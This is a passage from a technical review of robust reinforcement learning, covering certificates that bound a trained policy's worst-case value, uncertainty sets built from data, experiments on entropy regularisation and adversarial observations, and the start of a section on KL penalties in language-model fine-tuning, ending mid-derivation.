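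Of the learning policies that Wang and Si study, only the one designed to limit early losses needs a regulariser or a search for the worst kernel. The regret of standard learning algorithms grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so after a million steps the average regret per step is on the order of a thousandth, times a factor that depends on the problem.

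## What has to be proved about a trained neural network?

Guaranteeing a trained network's worst-case performance requires proving a lower bound on its policy's robust value. The regularisation theorems give such a bound when the nominal model is known and the values are exact, but a network trained on samples meets neither condition. A designer can instead train the policy by any method, with or without a regulariser, and then prove a bound by checking one inequality in every state.

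### The certificate condition

Let $v$ be any function of the state, such as the output of a second network. Suppose that in every state and for every kernel $P$ in the uncertainty set,

$$v(s)\le(T^\pi_P v)(s)+\epsilon,$$

where $T^\pi_P$ is the ordinary one-step update for the policy $\pi$. This is the same as requiring $v\le T^\pi v+\epsilon$ for the robust Bellman operator $T^\pi$. With $\epsilon=0$, it is the condition behind the coin-tosser's bound of 2.3, and a positive $\epsilon$ lets $v$ violate that condition slightly.

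The proof uses two properties of the update. Raising its input never lowers its output, and adding a constant $c$ to the input adds $\gamma c$ to the output. Applying the update to both sides of the inequality therefore gives $T^\pi_P v\le(T^\pi_P)^2v+\gamma\epsilon$, and so $v\le(T^\pi_P)^2v+\epsilon+\gamma\epsilon$. After $n$ rounds,

$$v\le(T^\pi_P)^n v+\epsilon\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}).$$

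As $n$ grows, the first term on the right converges to the policy's true value under $P$ and the second to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. So subtracting $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from $v$ gives a lower bound on the policy's value under every kernel in the set. This holds even if the set is not rectangular, and regardless of how $\pi$ and $v$ were found.

Small violations require large deductions from the guaranteed return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100, and a violation of 0.1 requires a deduction of 10. No smaller deduction would be safe in general. For example, if a state gives no reward and always leads back to itself, $v=10$ satisfies $10\le0.99\times10+0.1$, but the true value is 0.

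This limits how useful an accurate value network is. Suppose a network's output is within 0.05 of the robust value in every state. If it is 0.05 too high in one state and 0.05 too low in every state that follows, the violation is $0.05\times1.99\approx0.1$. The designer sees the violation but not the error, and so has to deduct 10 to correct for an error of 0.05. Training $v$ to satisfy the inequality can therefore be better than training it to be close to the true values.

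### Why checking the visited states is not enough

Suppose a process is in a safe state with a reward of 1 per step. Under the nominal kernel it stays there forever, so the return is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. The uncertainty set also contains kernels that send the process, with probability up to 0.01 per step, to a hazard state with no reward and no way out. The process never enters the hazard state during training, and the value network happens to output 100 there too.

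In the safe state, the inequality holds under every kernel because the network's value is 100 for both possible next states. In the hazard state, it fails by 1 because the network's value is 100 and the updated value is 99. A check of the visited states finds no violation and suggests a guaranteed return of 100, but the robust value is 50.25.

Under any kernel $P$, $v$ exceeds the true value by exactly the sum over all states of $v-T^\pi_Pv$, with the difference at each state multiplied by the discounted number of visits to that state under $P$. Here the difference at the hazard state is 1, and the policy makes 49.75 discounted visits to it under the worst kernel. Training data show visits only under the nominal kernel, where the policy never reaches the hazard state.

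The check must therefore cover every state that the process can reach under any kernel in the set. If the process never leaves a region under any of those kernels, the check can omit the states outside it.

Checking becomes harder still when the designer doesn't know the nominal kernel and can only sample from it. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study this problem for a fixed policy that should reach a target with probability 1. Their certificate gives each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target. They prove that no method can learn or verify such a certificate if the number of samples must be set in advance using only the number of states, the number of actions and the desired confidence.

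The counterexample has three states. From one of them, the process moves to the target with a tiny probability and otherwise stays where it is. Until a sample shows the move to the target, the data look exactly like data from a process that never gets there, for which no certificate exists. If the probability is one in a million, a learner that starts in this state needs about 3 million samples to succeed 95 per cent of the time, and a smaller probability would require more.

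If all non-zero transition probabilities are above a known lower limit, enough samples are very likely to reveal every possible transition. For example, if each possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing a particular one in 1,000 tries is at most about 0.00004. Akshay and colleagues then estimate the transition probabilities and use the expected number of steps to the target as the certificate. The certificate remains valid for the true probabilities if the total error in the estimates is below $1/B$, where $B$ is the largest expected number of steps.

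A designer who doesn't know $B$ can use a worst-case formula, but it requires the total error to be below about $10^{-14}$ if the smallest non-zero probability is 0.1 and the shortest route to the target takes up to 10 steps. The certificate remained valid in all seven test problems, the largest of which had 100 states, although the $1/B$ condition failed in three. In the 100-state problem, the condition allowed an error of 0.00009, but the actual error was 0.01.

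### What each approximation does to the guarantee

**Inexact optimisation** does the least harm, since the KL-regularised return is a valid lower bound against reward changes even for a half-trained policy. The designer doesn't need a value function to calculate this bound, because the regularised return is an average over trajectories from the nominal kernel and the policy network outputs the probabilities needed for the KL term at each step.

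Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the temperature is 0.1 and the reference policy chooses evenly between two actions. The regularised total of one trajectory then lies between −7 and 100. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. Here it implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true mean is at least the average over 10,000 new trajectories minus 1.3. Stopping each trajectory after 1,000 steps changes its total by less than 0.01. A designer with an accurate simulator can therefore certify a neural policy of any size against the reward changes in the KL set.

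**A changing temperature** does not invalidate the bound either. Many implementations adjust the temperature automatically to keep the policy's entropy near a target, so the reward set changes during training, and training never solves one fixed robust problem. But for the finished policy, the regularised return is a valid bound at every temperature. The designer can choose a temperature afterwards, multiply the KL divergence by it, and subtract the result from the nominal return. In the bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, the policy trained at temperature 1 guarantees 1.62 over the set for that temperature and 1.51 over the larger set for temperature 2, where the best policy guarantees 1.56.

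Replacing a table of values with a network causes more trouble, because protection against changed transitions depends on the values. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, note that the usual families of functions are not closed under robust updates, so updating a function in the family may produce one outside it. For example, take the family of straight lines, let the state be a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and let $v(x)=x$. If the nominal kernel moves the process to $x/2$, the average next value is $x/2$, which is also a straight line. If the adversary can also move it to $-x/2$, the worst next value is $-|x|/2$, and every straight line differs from this by at least 0.25 somewhere between −1 and 1.

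**Estimated value norms** can make the penalty far too small. The exact regularisers for transition errors contain the norm or the spread of the values over all states, which nobody can compute when there are too many states to list. Derman and colleagues estimate the norm from random batches of stored transitions and smooth it with a moving average. Their formula sums the squared values over the batch. If a million states have equal values, a batch of 128 gives a norm 88 times too small, so the policy trains against a radius smaller than the designer specified by the same factor.

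The spread of the values does not depend on the number of states in this way, but a sampled batch can miss it altogether. Suppose one state in a million has a value of 0 and the others have a value of 100. Half the gap between the highest and lowest values is 50, but if every state is equally likely to appear, only about one batch in 8,000 contains the bad state. The other batches give a spread of 0 and therefore no penalty. Derman and colleagues leave the theory for infinite state spaces and function approximation to future work.

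Derman and colleagues prove that a tabular version of their learning algorithm converges to the optimal robust values for sa-rectangular sets, provided that it visits every state and action infinitely often. The theorem does not bound the error of a policy trained on finite data, such as a million steps.

Ghosh and colleagues give a finite-sample result. Their algorithm learns by interacting with the nominal environment. Its regret is the total gap, over all episodes, between the best robust value and the robust values of the policies it used. The regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average gap shrinks to zero. The bound depends on a measure of how hard it is to fit the robust updates with the chosen family of functions, and doesn't grow with the number of states or actions. The result covers sa-rectangular sets and assumes that no altered kernel allows a transition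 that is impossible under the nominal one. Without that assumption, the number of samples needed can be exponentially large.

A small regret means that the policies were close to the best robust value on average, but that value may be low, and a small regret does not rule this out. The "policy certificate" in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation. It is a number computed from the data that, with high probability, exceeds the gap between the current policy and the best one. Dann and colleagues showed how to compute it efficiently for problems small enough to tabulate. It helps decide when to stop training, but it compares policies in a single environment and does not give a lower bound on the robust value.

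Hidden states make the value function unreliable. For example, a robot's sensors might be unable to distinguish a dry floor from a slippery one. The policy earns 10 on the dry floor and 2 on the slippery one, and each occurs half the time in training. A value network that receives only the sensor readings learns the average, 6. If every floor is slippery after deployment, the return is 2, even though the robot moves on each floor just as it did in training.

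The verifier can avoid this by using the full state even though the policy cannot. A policy that acts on sensor readings still gives a probability to each action in each full state, so the certificate condition applies unchanged. If the policy is a network with a memory, the verifier adds the contents of the memory to the state. This enlarges the problem and weakens the bound, because the robust update lets the adversary choose different transitions for different memories, although the floor doesn't depend on what the robot remembers. The bound is still valid but may be as loose as the one from a rectangular hull. The guarantee against reward changes doesn't have this difficulty if the reference policy is uniform, since the adversary's limit then applies in every full state, whatever the policy observes.

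### Checking the inequality for a network

If the states can be listed, a neural policy is no harder to certify than any other. The designer runs the network once in each state, stores the action probabilities in a table, and evaluates the table with the robust Bellman operator. The difficulty depends on the number of states and hardly at all on the size of the network.

In a continuous space, the designer can check a grid of points and bound how much the violation can grow between them. Suppose that each coordinate of the state lies between 0 and 1, and that the violation changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. With 100 points per coordinate, every state is within 0.005 of a grid point, so the violation anywhere is at most 0.05 above the largest value on the grid. At a discount factor of 0.99, this allowance lowers the certificate by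 5 out of 100. With six coordinates, the grid has $10^{12}$ points, and cutting that reduction from 5 to 0.5 would take $10^{18}$ points.

Akshay and colleagues describe a more efficient approach from earlier work, in which one program proposes a neural certificate and another searches for a state where it fails. The two alternate until the search proves that no such state exists. That earlier work assumes a known kernel.

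At each point, the verifier also needs the minimum over the uncertainty set or a proven lower bound on it, and a search for bad kernels provides neither. For KL sets, the formula with a penalty on the adversary gives a valid lower bound at every penalty coefficient $\lambda$. A network can therefore output $\lambda$ for each state and action, and a poor value lowers the certified bound without invalidating it. Ghosh and colleagues use dual formulas of this kind in training. However, the formula averages over next states under the nominal kernel, so an estimate from samples that miss a rare bad state will be too high.

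Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, ask whether ordinary training could produce the certificate as a by-product. They consider requirements on a whole run, such as a robot returning to its charger again and again. If a policy meets such a requirement with probability 1, and the time it takes satisfies some conditions, then its value function $V$ under a suitable reward yields a certificate, $1/(1-\gamma)-V$. The designer then only has to evaluate the policy and check the result, which is easier than searching for a certificate from scratch.

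The check is still needed because a trained policy may not meet the requirement and a learned value function may be wrong. The proof guarantees only that the certificate falls by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ per step where it has to fall. Here $H$ is an upper limit on the expected time to the next reward. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=100$, the guaranteed fall is 0.0037 on a scale from 0 to 100, so errors of 0.002 in the values could hide it. Abate and colleagues tested the method on a finite grid world with a known kernel, where they solved for the values exactly.

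### Building the uncertainty set from data

The usual method starts by counting transitions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes how to use the counts to calculate an interval for each state, action and next state. Each interval contains the true probability with confidence $1-\delta/N$, where $N$ is the number of probabilities to estimate. If a state-action pair has no data, its intervals run from 0 to 1. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true kernel lies in the set of all kernels that fit the intervals. In that case, the robust value is a valid bound even for a policy that the designer chose using the same data.

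Requiring many intervals to hold at once widens each one surprisingly little. With 1,000 samples of one transition, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent interval of ±0.043 for its probability. For a million probabilities, each estimated from 1,000 samples, it gives intervals of ±0.094 that all hold together with 95 per cent confidence.

The effect on long-run returns is much larger. Suppose that each action has two possible next states and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of $\delta=0.094$, the earlier bound on the loss, $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, is more than 900, which is useless because returns cannot exceed 100. Reducing the bound to 10 would take about 8.6 million samples for each state and action. Computing the robust value directly usually gives a better answer than this formula, but the number of samples needed still rises steeply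 with the horizon.

The same data give tighter bounds on the transition probabilities if we know how those probabilities are related. In one of Schnitzer and colleagues' examples, a Mars rover communicates through satellite channels of unknown reliability, and the chance of success at each position is a known combination of these reliabilities. The interval for the chance of success at one position therefore restricts the possible reliabilities, which narrows the range of probabilities at all the other positions.

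The exact set is coupled, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in larger sets that standard methods can handle. One version finds the lowest and highest probability that each distinct formula in the model can give, consistent with all the data. The table gives the resulting bounds, at 99.9 per cent confidence after 100,000 simulated runs, on the rover's probability of success under the best policy for the true model.

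| Number of states | Bounds from the intervals alone | Bounds using the shared reliabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| 550,447 | 0 to 0.895 | 0.619 to 0.647 |
| 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |

The data give no guarantee with intervals alone, but they give a useful one when the shared reliabilities are included. That calculation took about 38 minutes for the largest model. The calculation with the tighter sa-rectangular hull of the exact set exceeded the two-hour limit on all three models.

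The method depends on the assumed formulas, but it can also test them. Sometimes no reliability values fit all the intervals. If the formulas are right, this happens with probability at most 0.1 per cent, so finding no such values is strong evidence against the formulas.

To build a Bayesian set, the designer starts with a prior distribution over kernels, updates it with the data, and chooses a set that contains, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. The policy then earns at least its robust value with 95 per cent probability, given the prior and the data. A confidence set needs no prior, but its 95 per cent is how often the method would produce a set containing the true kernel over repeated data sets.

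For rare events, the prior can matter more than the data. Suppose a failure has not occurred in 1,000 tries. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the 95 per cent upper limit is 0.003. With a Beta prior that has a mean of one in 100,000 and the weight of 100,000 earlier tries, the same data give a limit of 0.00003, which is a hundred times lower.

### Why training data cannot bound a future change

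Suppose two worlds are identical until training ends, and then the floor becomes slippery in one of them while the other stays the same. The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method that uses only these data gives the same bounds in both. A bound that is valid in the world that changes has to allow for the slippery floor, but we cannot tell from the data how slippery it will be.

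More data can even reduce the protection, because confidence sets shrink. Suppose the estimated probability of a successful step is 0.8. With 100 samples, the 95 per cent interval is ±0.136, which includes a later fall to 0.75. With 10,000 samples, the interval is ±0.014, which excludes it. The larger sample describes the old environment better. The smaller sample's interval includes the fall only by coincidence, because its width doesn't depend on how much the floor might change.

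The designer can bound the two kinds of uncertainty separately and add the bounds. If the estimate is within 0.014 of the old probability, and the new probability is within 0.05 of the old one, then the new probability is within 0.064 of the estimate. The data justify the 0.014, but the 0.05 has to come from other knowledge, such as the range of floors on which the robot will work.

Data from many environments can supply some of that knowledge. In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) assume that environments come from an unknown probability distribution. They compute a policy that is robust to every environment in a finite sample, aiming for a probabilistic guarantee for environments outside the sample.

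Suppose a designer finishes training a policy, then finds its expected return in 299 new, independently drawn environments. If more than 1 per cent of all environments had a return below the lowest one found, the chance of drawing none of those environments would be less than $0.99^{299}$, which is just under 5 per cent. So with 95 per cent confidence, the policy earns at least the lowest observed return in at least 99 per cent of environments. Extending the claim to 99.99 per cent of environments takes about 30,000 samples.

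This guarantee applies to any neural policy, because it doesn't require a rectangular set, a value function or a list of states. It does require exact returns, or an allowance for the error in estimating them. It doesn't limit how low the return may fall in the remaining environments, and it holds only if the environment after deployment comes from the same distribution as the samples. For example, if a robot is tested on floors from 299 warehouses, the guarantee covers a randomly chosen warehouse of the same kind but not a ship's deck.

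## What have experiments shown?

In simulated control tasks, policies trained with an entropy bonus often cope better than unregularised ones with moderate changes, such as a heavier robot or a new obstacle. The benefit depends on the task, and the bonus can also make a policy perform worse when nothing changes. None of the experiments gives a lower bound on the robust value, because each one covers only some of the possible changes.

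Many of the studies use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains neural networks with an entropy bonus. They often compare it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy and does not aim for high entropy.

### Heavier robots, new obstacles and a displaced hole

Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC on simulated walking and hopping robots and then changed the robots' masses. They compared SAC with two methods that train a policy against a second player that disturbs the actions or the dynamics. Over 30 episodes and five training runs, SAC with a large entropy weight did at least as well as these purpose-built methods. SAC was also the more modern algorithm, so they tried the other methods with larger networks, a second value network or more exploration. This made little difference, except that one of them became the best method for heavy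 hopping robots when given larger networks.

In another task, the researchers trained two policies to push a puck to a goal with a robot arm, then put three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the direct route. The policies used the same code but different entropy weights, 0.01 and 0.00001. The policy with the lower weight, which was nearly unregularised, always used the same route and almost always hit the blocks. The other policy used many routes and often got past. An obstacle on one route leaves the others open, so mixing routes helps for the same reason as in the earlier example where two actions share one failure budget.

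Random noise alone does not reproduce this behaviour. In a navigation task with penalised regions near the start, the entropy-trained policy moved precisely at first and varied its path more later, where mistakes lost less reward. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. Adding noise to the unregularised policy also got it around the obstacle, but only by sending it into the penalised regions.

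In the hardest test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole. For each policy, the researchers searched for the worst displacement of the hole using CMA-ES, a method that tries random variations and concentrates on the most harmful. With small displacements, both policies succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-trained policy still succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

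The search tailored the displacement to each policy, so this test comes closer to measuring the robust value than a test with random changes would. The search found that the unregularised policy can fail at 1.5 cm. It found no failure for the entropy-trained policy at that distance, but one could still exist. The result also doesn't test the theorem on changed transitions, because that theorem requires a "pessimistic" training reward and the robot trained on an ordinary reward of 100 for inserting the peg, plus smaller rewards for progress.

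### Spreading over actions or over states

Ashlag and colleagues compared policy entropy with state entropy, which rewards a policy for visiting many states evenly. Their first task was an empty 8 by 8 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. They trained 25 policies with each method and tested each policy for 200 episodes. To keep the comparison fair, they gave each method the largest entropy weight that reduced its ordinary performance by less than 5 per cent. The state-entropy method also included some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it.

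| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A wall six cells long in a random column | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven single blocked cells in random places | Both kinds of entropy help, policy entropy slightly more |
| The goal in a random cell | Policy entropy helps, state entropy helps more |

A policy with random actions can still follow one main route with small detours, which are enough to get around a single blocked cell but not a long wall. State entropy regularisation favours policies that use different routes. It also did best in a puck-pushing task with three blocks in the way, much like the one Eysenbach and Levine used.

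The result for the moved goal fits the theory of reward changes. Moving the goal takes a reward from one cell and adds it to another, so the average reward over cells stays the same. The state-entropy set includes such changes at high temperatures. The KL set excludes them because, next to the old goal, one action's reward falls and no other action's reward rises.

Ashlag and colleagues also took a policy trained with both kinds of entropy and continued training it for 2 million steps with state entropy alone. The policy's actions became much less random, but it coped with the obstacle about as well as before. In this task, the protection seems to come from the variety of places the puck visits, and random actions seem mainly to help the policy learn that variety.

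The advantage of state entropy shrinks when training estimates the entropy from few trajectories. With four trajectories per estimate, the confidence interval for state entropy included the average result for policy entropy. Performance in the training environment hardly changed, so a designer who tested only there would not notice the loss. As the entropy weight increased, performance with the obstacle improved and then levelled off.

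### Why entropy can lead towards safety or towards failure

An entropy bonus also changes which states a policy prefers. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Viability of Future Actions*, using a grid world where the agent walks past a cliff. At the edge, one of the four actions is fatal, so a policy that never falls can have an entropy of at most $\log3\approx1.10$ there, compared with $\log4\approx1.39$ further away. At temperature 1, the maximum entropy bonus per step is therefore about 0.29 lower at the edge. Higher temperatures moved the agent's most likely path further from the cliff. This path took longer but withstood more random disturbance of the actions than the agent had met in training.

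Without a penalty for falling, the agent has no reason to treat the fatal action differently. With any finite penalty, an entropy-regularised policy still has a small probability of taking fatal actions. Massiani and colleagues prove that, above a certain penalty, the most likely action in each state is the same as if falling were forbidden, so a designer can run that action instead of sampling. They measure whether the agent avoids failure, not how much return it keeps. They contrast their result with classical robust control, which provides worst-case guarantees, and present the link between entropy and resistance to noise as an empirical finding.

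The same preference can also hurt performance. Zhang, Chang and Gao compared SAC with PPO on six control tasks. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping. SAC learned well with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with a realistic one, while PPO succeeded.

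The difficult tasks contain critical moments when only a narrow range of actions works. When the vehicle is about to leave its path, it has to brake and steer back. Once it has left, all actions are about equally bad, so the policy can choose almost at random and receive a large entropy bonus, which raises the estimated value of the actions that lead off the path. At one critical moment, SAC steered further off the path. A second value network, trained on the same data but without the entropy term, correctly gave its highest values to a small region of actions that included braking and steering back.

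SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so comparing them does not show that entropy caused SAC's failures. Zhang, Chang and Gao therefore modified SAC to use the second network's values wherever the two networks disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected the failures on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, which is better evidence that entropy caused them. They do not propose the change as a practical method, because comparing the networks across all actions is too hard in large problems.

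In both studies, entropy draws the policy towards states where many actions are about equally good. Near the cliff these are the safe states, but for the vehicle they are the states in which it has already failed. Which outcome occurs can depend on the size of the penalty for failure. In the earlier example from Zhang, Chang and Gao, the regularised policy goes to the bad state about 58 per cent of the time when the penalty there is 1. If the penalty were 5, it would go to the good state about 97 per cent of the time.

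### Twice-regularised training

Derman and colleagues tested whether their value-dependent penalty can replace a search for the worst model. On a 5 by 5 grid, evaluating a policy with the penalty took 0.02 seconds and gave the same values as robust evaluation with an optimisation solver, which took 54.8 seconds. The table lists their timings for other tasks.

| Computation | Ordinary | Twice-regularised | Robust, with a solver |
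|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate one policy on the grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Find the best policy on the grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| One learning step with a table of values | 0.0012 ms | 0.0077 ms | 30 ms |
| One learning step with a neural network (Cartpole) | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

The first row corresponds to a speed-up of about 2,700 times over a general-purpose solver. The speed-up over the specialised algorithms of Ho and colleagues would probably be smaller.

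The timings in the third row come from a 10 by 10 grid where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. After training, the researchers made the rover move in a random direction more often. The twice-regularised policy performed about as well as the robust one, and both lost less performance than the ordinary policy.

The experiments with neural networks used three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountaincar). Each method was used to train five networks per task, which were then tested with changes to physical properties such as gravity. The twice-regularised networks did about as well as the robust ones, and both usually did better than ordinarily trained networks. The methods did not differ when the pole's mass changed. In Mountaincar, the twice-regularised networks performed much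 better than either alternative when gravity changed, but they had also learned the original task better. Both twice-regularised and robust training also helped when the physics changed abruptly 20 steps into an episode.

These gains are hard to attribute to the theory. Derman and colleagues used the same radius, 0.0001, for every state and action, so the penalty

$$c=\alpha^r+\gamma\,\alpha^P\|v\|$$

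is the same at every step. Cartpole pays 1 per step until the pole falls, and the other two tasks cost 1 per step until the agent reaches its goal. The penalty turns these rewards into $1-c$ and $-1-c$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as $c$ is below 1. The exact solution of the penalised problem is therefore the ordinary optimal policy. Any difference in robustness must come from the way the networks learn, such as how close they get to the optimum. A test of the theory would need radii that differ between states, or an uncertainty set whose penalty does.

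### Comparisons with purpose-built methods

More recent work finds a clearer advantage for methods designed for robustness than Eysenbach and Levine did. *DR-SAC* (2025) presents a version of SAC that also trains against uncertainty about the transitions. Like the methods it was compared with, it learns from fixed datasets. In one test, its average reward was over 40 per cent higher than SAC's after a 120 per cent change in mass. In Cartpole with added noise, it improved on SAC by over 75 per cent. But RFQI, another method designed for robustness, performed poorly in some of the same experiments, so robust training is not always better than entropy regularisation alone.

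The broadest comparison is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which put 17 robust algorithms into one software library and tested them under 273 configurations of changes, including changes to observations, actions, physics and timing. The robust methods did better on average than standard ones such as SAC and PPO, but both groups got much worse as the changes grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so a designer can't assume that a method will handle the changes it was built for.

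The entropy weight also affects such comparisons, because Eysenbach and Levine found protection only at relatively large weights. When they moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into an episode, only the policy with the largest weight coped with big displacements, though every policy did well without the disturbance. A poor result for SAC at a small weight is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform at a larger one.

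Some experiments measure recovery through further learning rather than robustness. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adds a KL term to SAC and tests it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. After 300,000 training steps, friction suddenly rose to 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times its original value. The version with the KL term recovered faster each time, and at the highest friction ordinary SAC never regained its earlier performance. However, a worst-case guarantee for a fixed policy concerns the return before any further learning.

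### Altered observations

Other work keeps the environment fixed and lets an adversary change what the policy observes. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies methods that use a KL penalty against such an adversary. The penalty compares the policy's action probabilities at the true observation with those at the worst altered observation nearby, so it discourages large changes in behaviour in response to small changes in input. It doesn't involve a reference policy.

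A policy that is protected against altered observations may not be protected against altered transitions. In the three-state example, a policy that always takes action 1 behaves the same whatever it observes, so its KL penalty is zero and false observations cannot hurt it. But its robust value is 0 if $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

Some tests of a changed environment don't change the transitions. Eysenbach and Levine also trained a robot to press a button and then tested it with the button in a different place. They made this change by shifting the button's position in the robot's observations, so the result is evidence about altered observations.

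Andam and colleagues tested policies for three simulated robots, using 2,328 learned attackers for each combination of method and robot. Earlier studies used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216. The attackers fall into three families based on how they learn to do harm. The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across the three families. The WocaR-RL method favours actions with a high estimated worst-case value.

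| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| KL penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Both | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |

The KL penalty alone protected HalfCheetah fairly well but left Walker2d with less than a tenth of its return. Combining the methods helped in all three tasks, though it lowered returns somewhat when there was no attack. Andam and colleagues also adjusted the penalty's weight automatically during training, raising it when the estimated loss under attack was too high. Versions of this approach had the highest worst result for each robot: 4,802 for HalfCheetah, 1,487 for Hopper and 4,644 for Walker2d.

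They also prove that the loss under attack is at most

$$\frac{2\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the average total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 20,000. An average distance of 0.005 is then enough to make the bound useless, since it allows the loss of the entire possible return of 100. Training also replaces the largest possible reward with the largest one observed and leaves out some terms of the bound, so it doesn't certify the resulting policy.

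### What a test can establish

Apart from sampling error, a search for harmful changes gives only an upper bound on the robust value, and that bound can depend heavily on the search. One of Andam and colleagues' HalfCheetah policies earned 4,681 against one family of attackers and 3,728 against another. Testing against only the first family would have overstated the worst known result by about a quarter. Even the lower figure may be well above the true worst case. Andam and colleagues also chose which policies to report partly by their performance under attack, which makes the published results look somewhat better.

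However, if a policy fails under even one permitted change, that result disproves any guarantee that the policy succeeds under every permitted change.

Testing can put a lower bound on worst-case performance when there are few enough possible changes to try them all. In Ashlag and colleagues' grid, the long wall can stand in at most six columns. About 960 runs per column would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a policy's true success rate is no more than 0.05 below its observed rate in any column. The seven blocked cells have millions of possible arrangements, so testing them all is impractical. For a continuous set, such as all displacements of a hole up to 2 cm, a designer also needs a proven limit on how much performance can change between the tested points.

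Published averages don't measure worst-case performance. Ashlag and colleagues' confidence intervals are for average performance over random obstacles and 25 training runs. A designer deploys one policy, which may be worse than the average of the 25 and may meet the worst obstacle.

Random trials can still put an upper limit on a policy's failure rate in ordinary operation. The earlier calculation for sampled environments also applies to independent trials, each run in conditions drawn at random from those the policy will meet after deployment. If a finished policy completes 300 such trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With one failure in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

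This limit applies to the average over all conditions, not to each one. Suppose a robot always falls on one type of floor, and only on that type, which makes up 0.5 per cent of the floors it will meet. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent, so it has about a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials.

The designer has to test each type of floor separately to show that the failure rate is low on all of them. With 100 types, it takes about 757 failure-free trials per type, or about 76,000 in total, to show with 95 per cent overall confidence that every failure rate is below 1 per cent.

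## Does the KL penalty make language models and agents robust?

The KL penalty gives a language model some protection against errors in a learned reward, as long as the errors on rare responses are not too large. It gives no guarantee against changes in the tools, websites and other software that an agent uses. Researchers who want robustness to such changes alter the training examples or add a different penalty.

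### Text generation as a one-step problem

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer starts with a reference model that already follows instructions and trains it further on human preferences. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, describe the usual two stages. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers a response with reward $r_1$ to one with reward $r_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r_2-r_1})$. The developer then trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

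$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Bigl[r(x,y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Bigr],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. This is the KL-regularised objective, with prompts as states and whole responses as actions, and its solution is the softmax policy.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each response takes many actions. But each transition only appends the chosen token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The transition kernel is therefore known exactly, and only the rewards and prompts are uncertain.

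The penalty does not protect against a change in the prompts. Suppose a model gets a reward of 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones, and one training prompt in ten is hard. Its average reward in training is 0.82, but this falls to 0.5 if half of the users' prompts are hard. The guarantee against reward errors assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same.

### How large a reward error the penalty covers

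Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the amount by which the learned reward of a response exceeds its true reward. By the duality that Brekelmans and colleagues worked out, the model's true expected reward is at least its KL-regularised value if, for every prompt,

$$\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\Delta(x,y)/\tau}\le1.$$

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing. It is therefore more useful to look at how much the trained model improves on the reference model. For a given prompt, the inequality behind the duality gives

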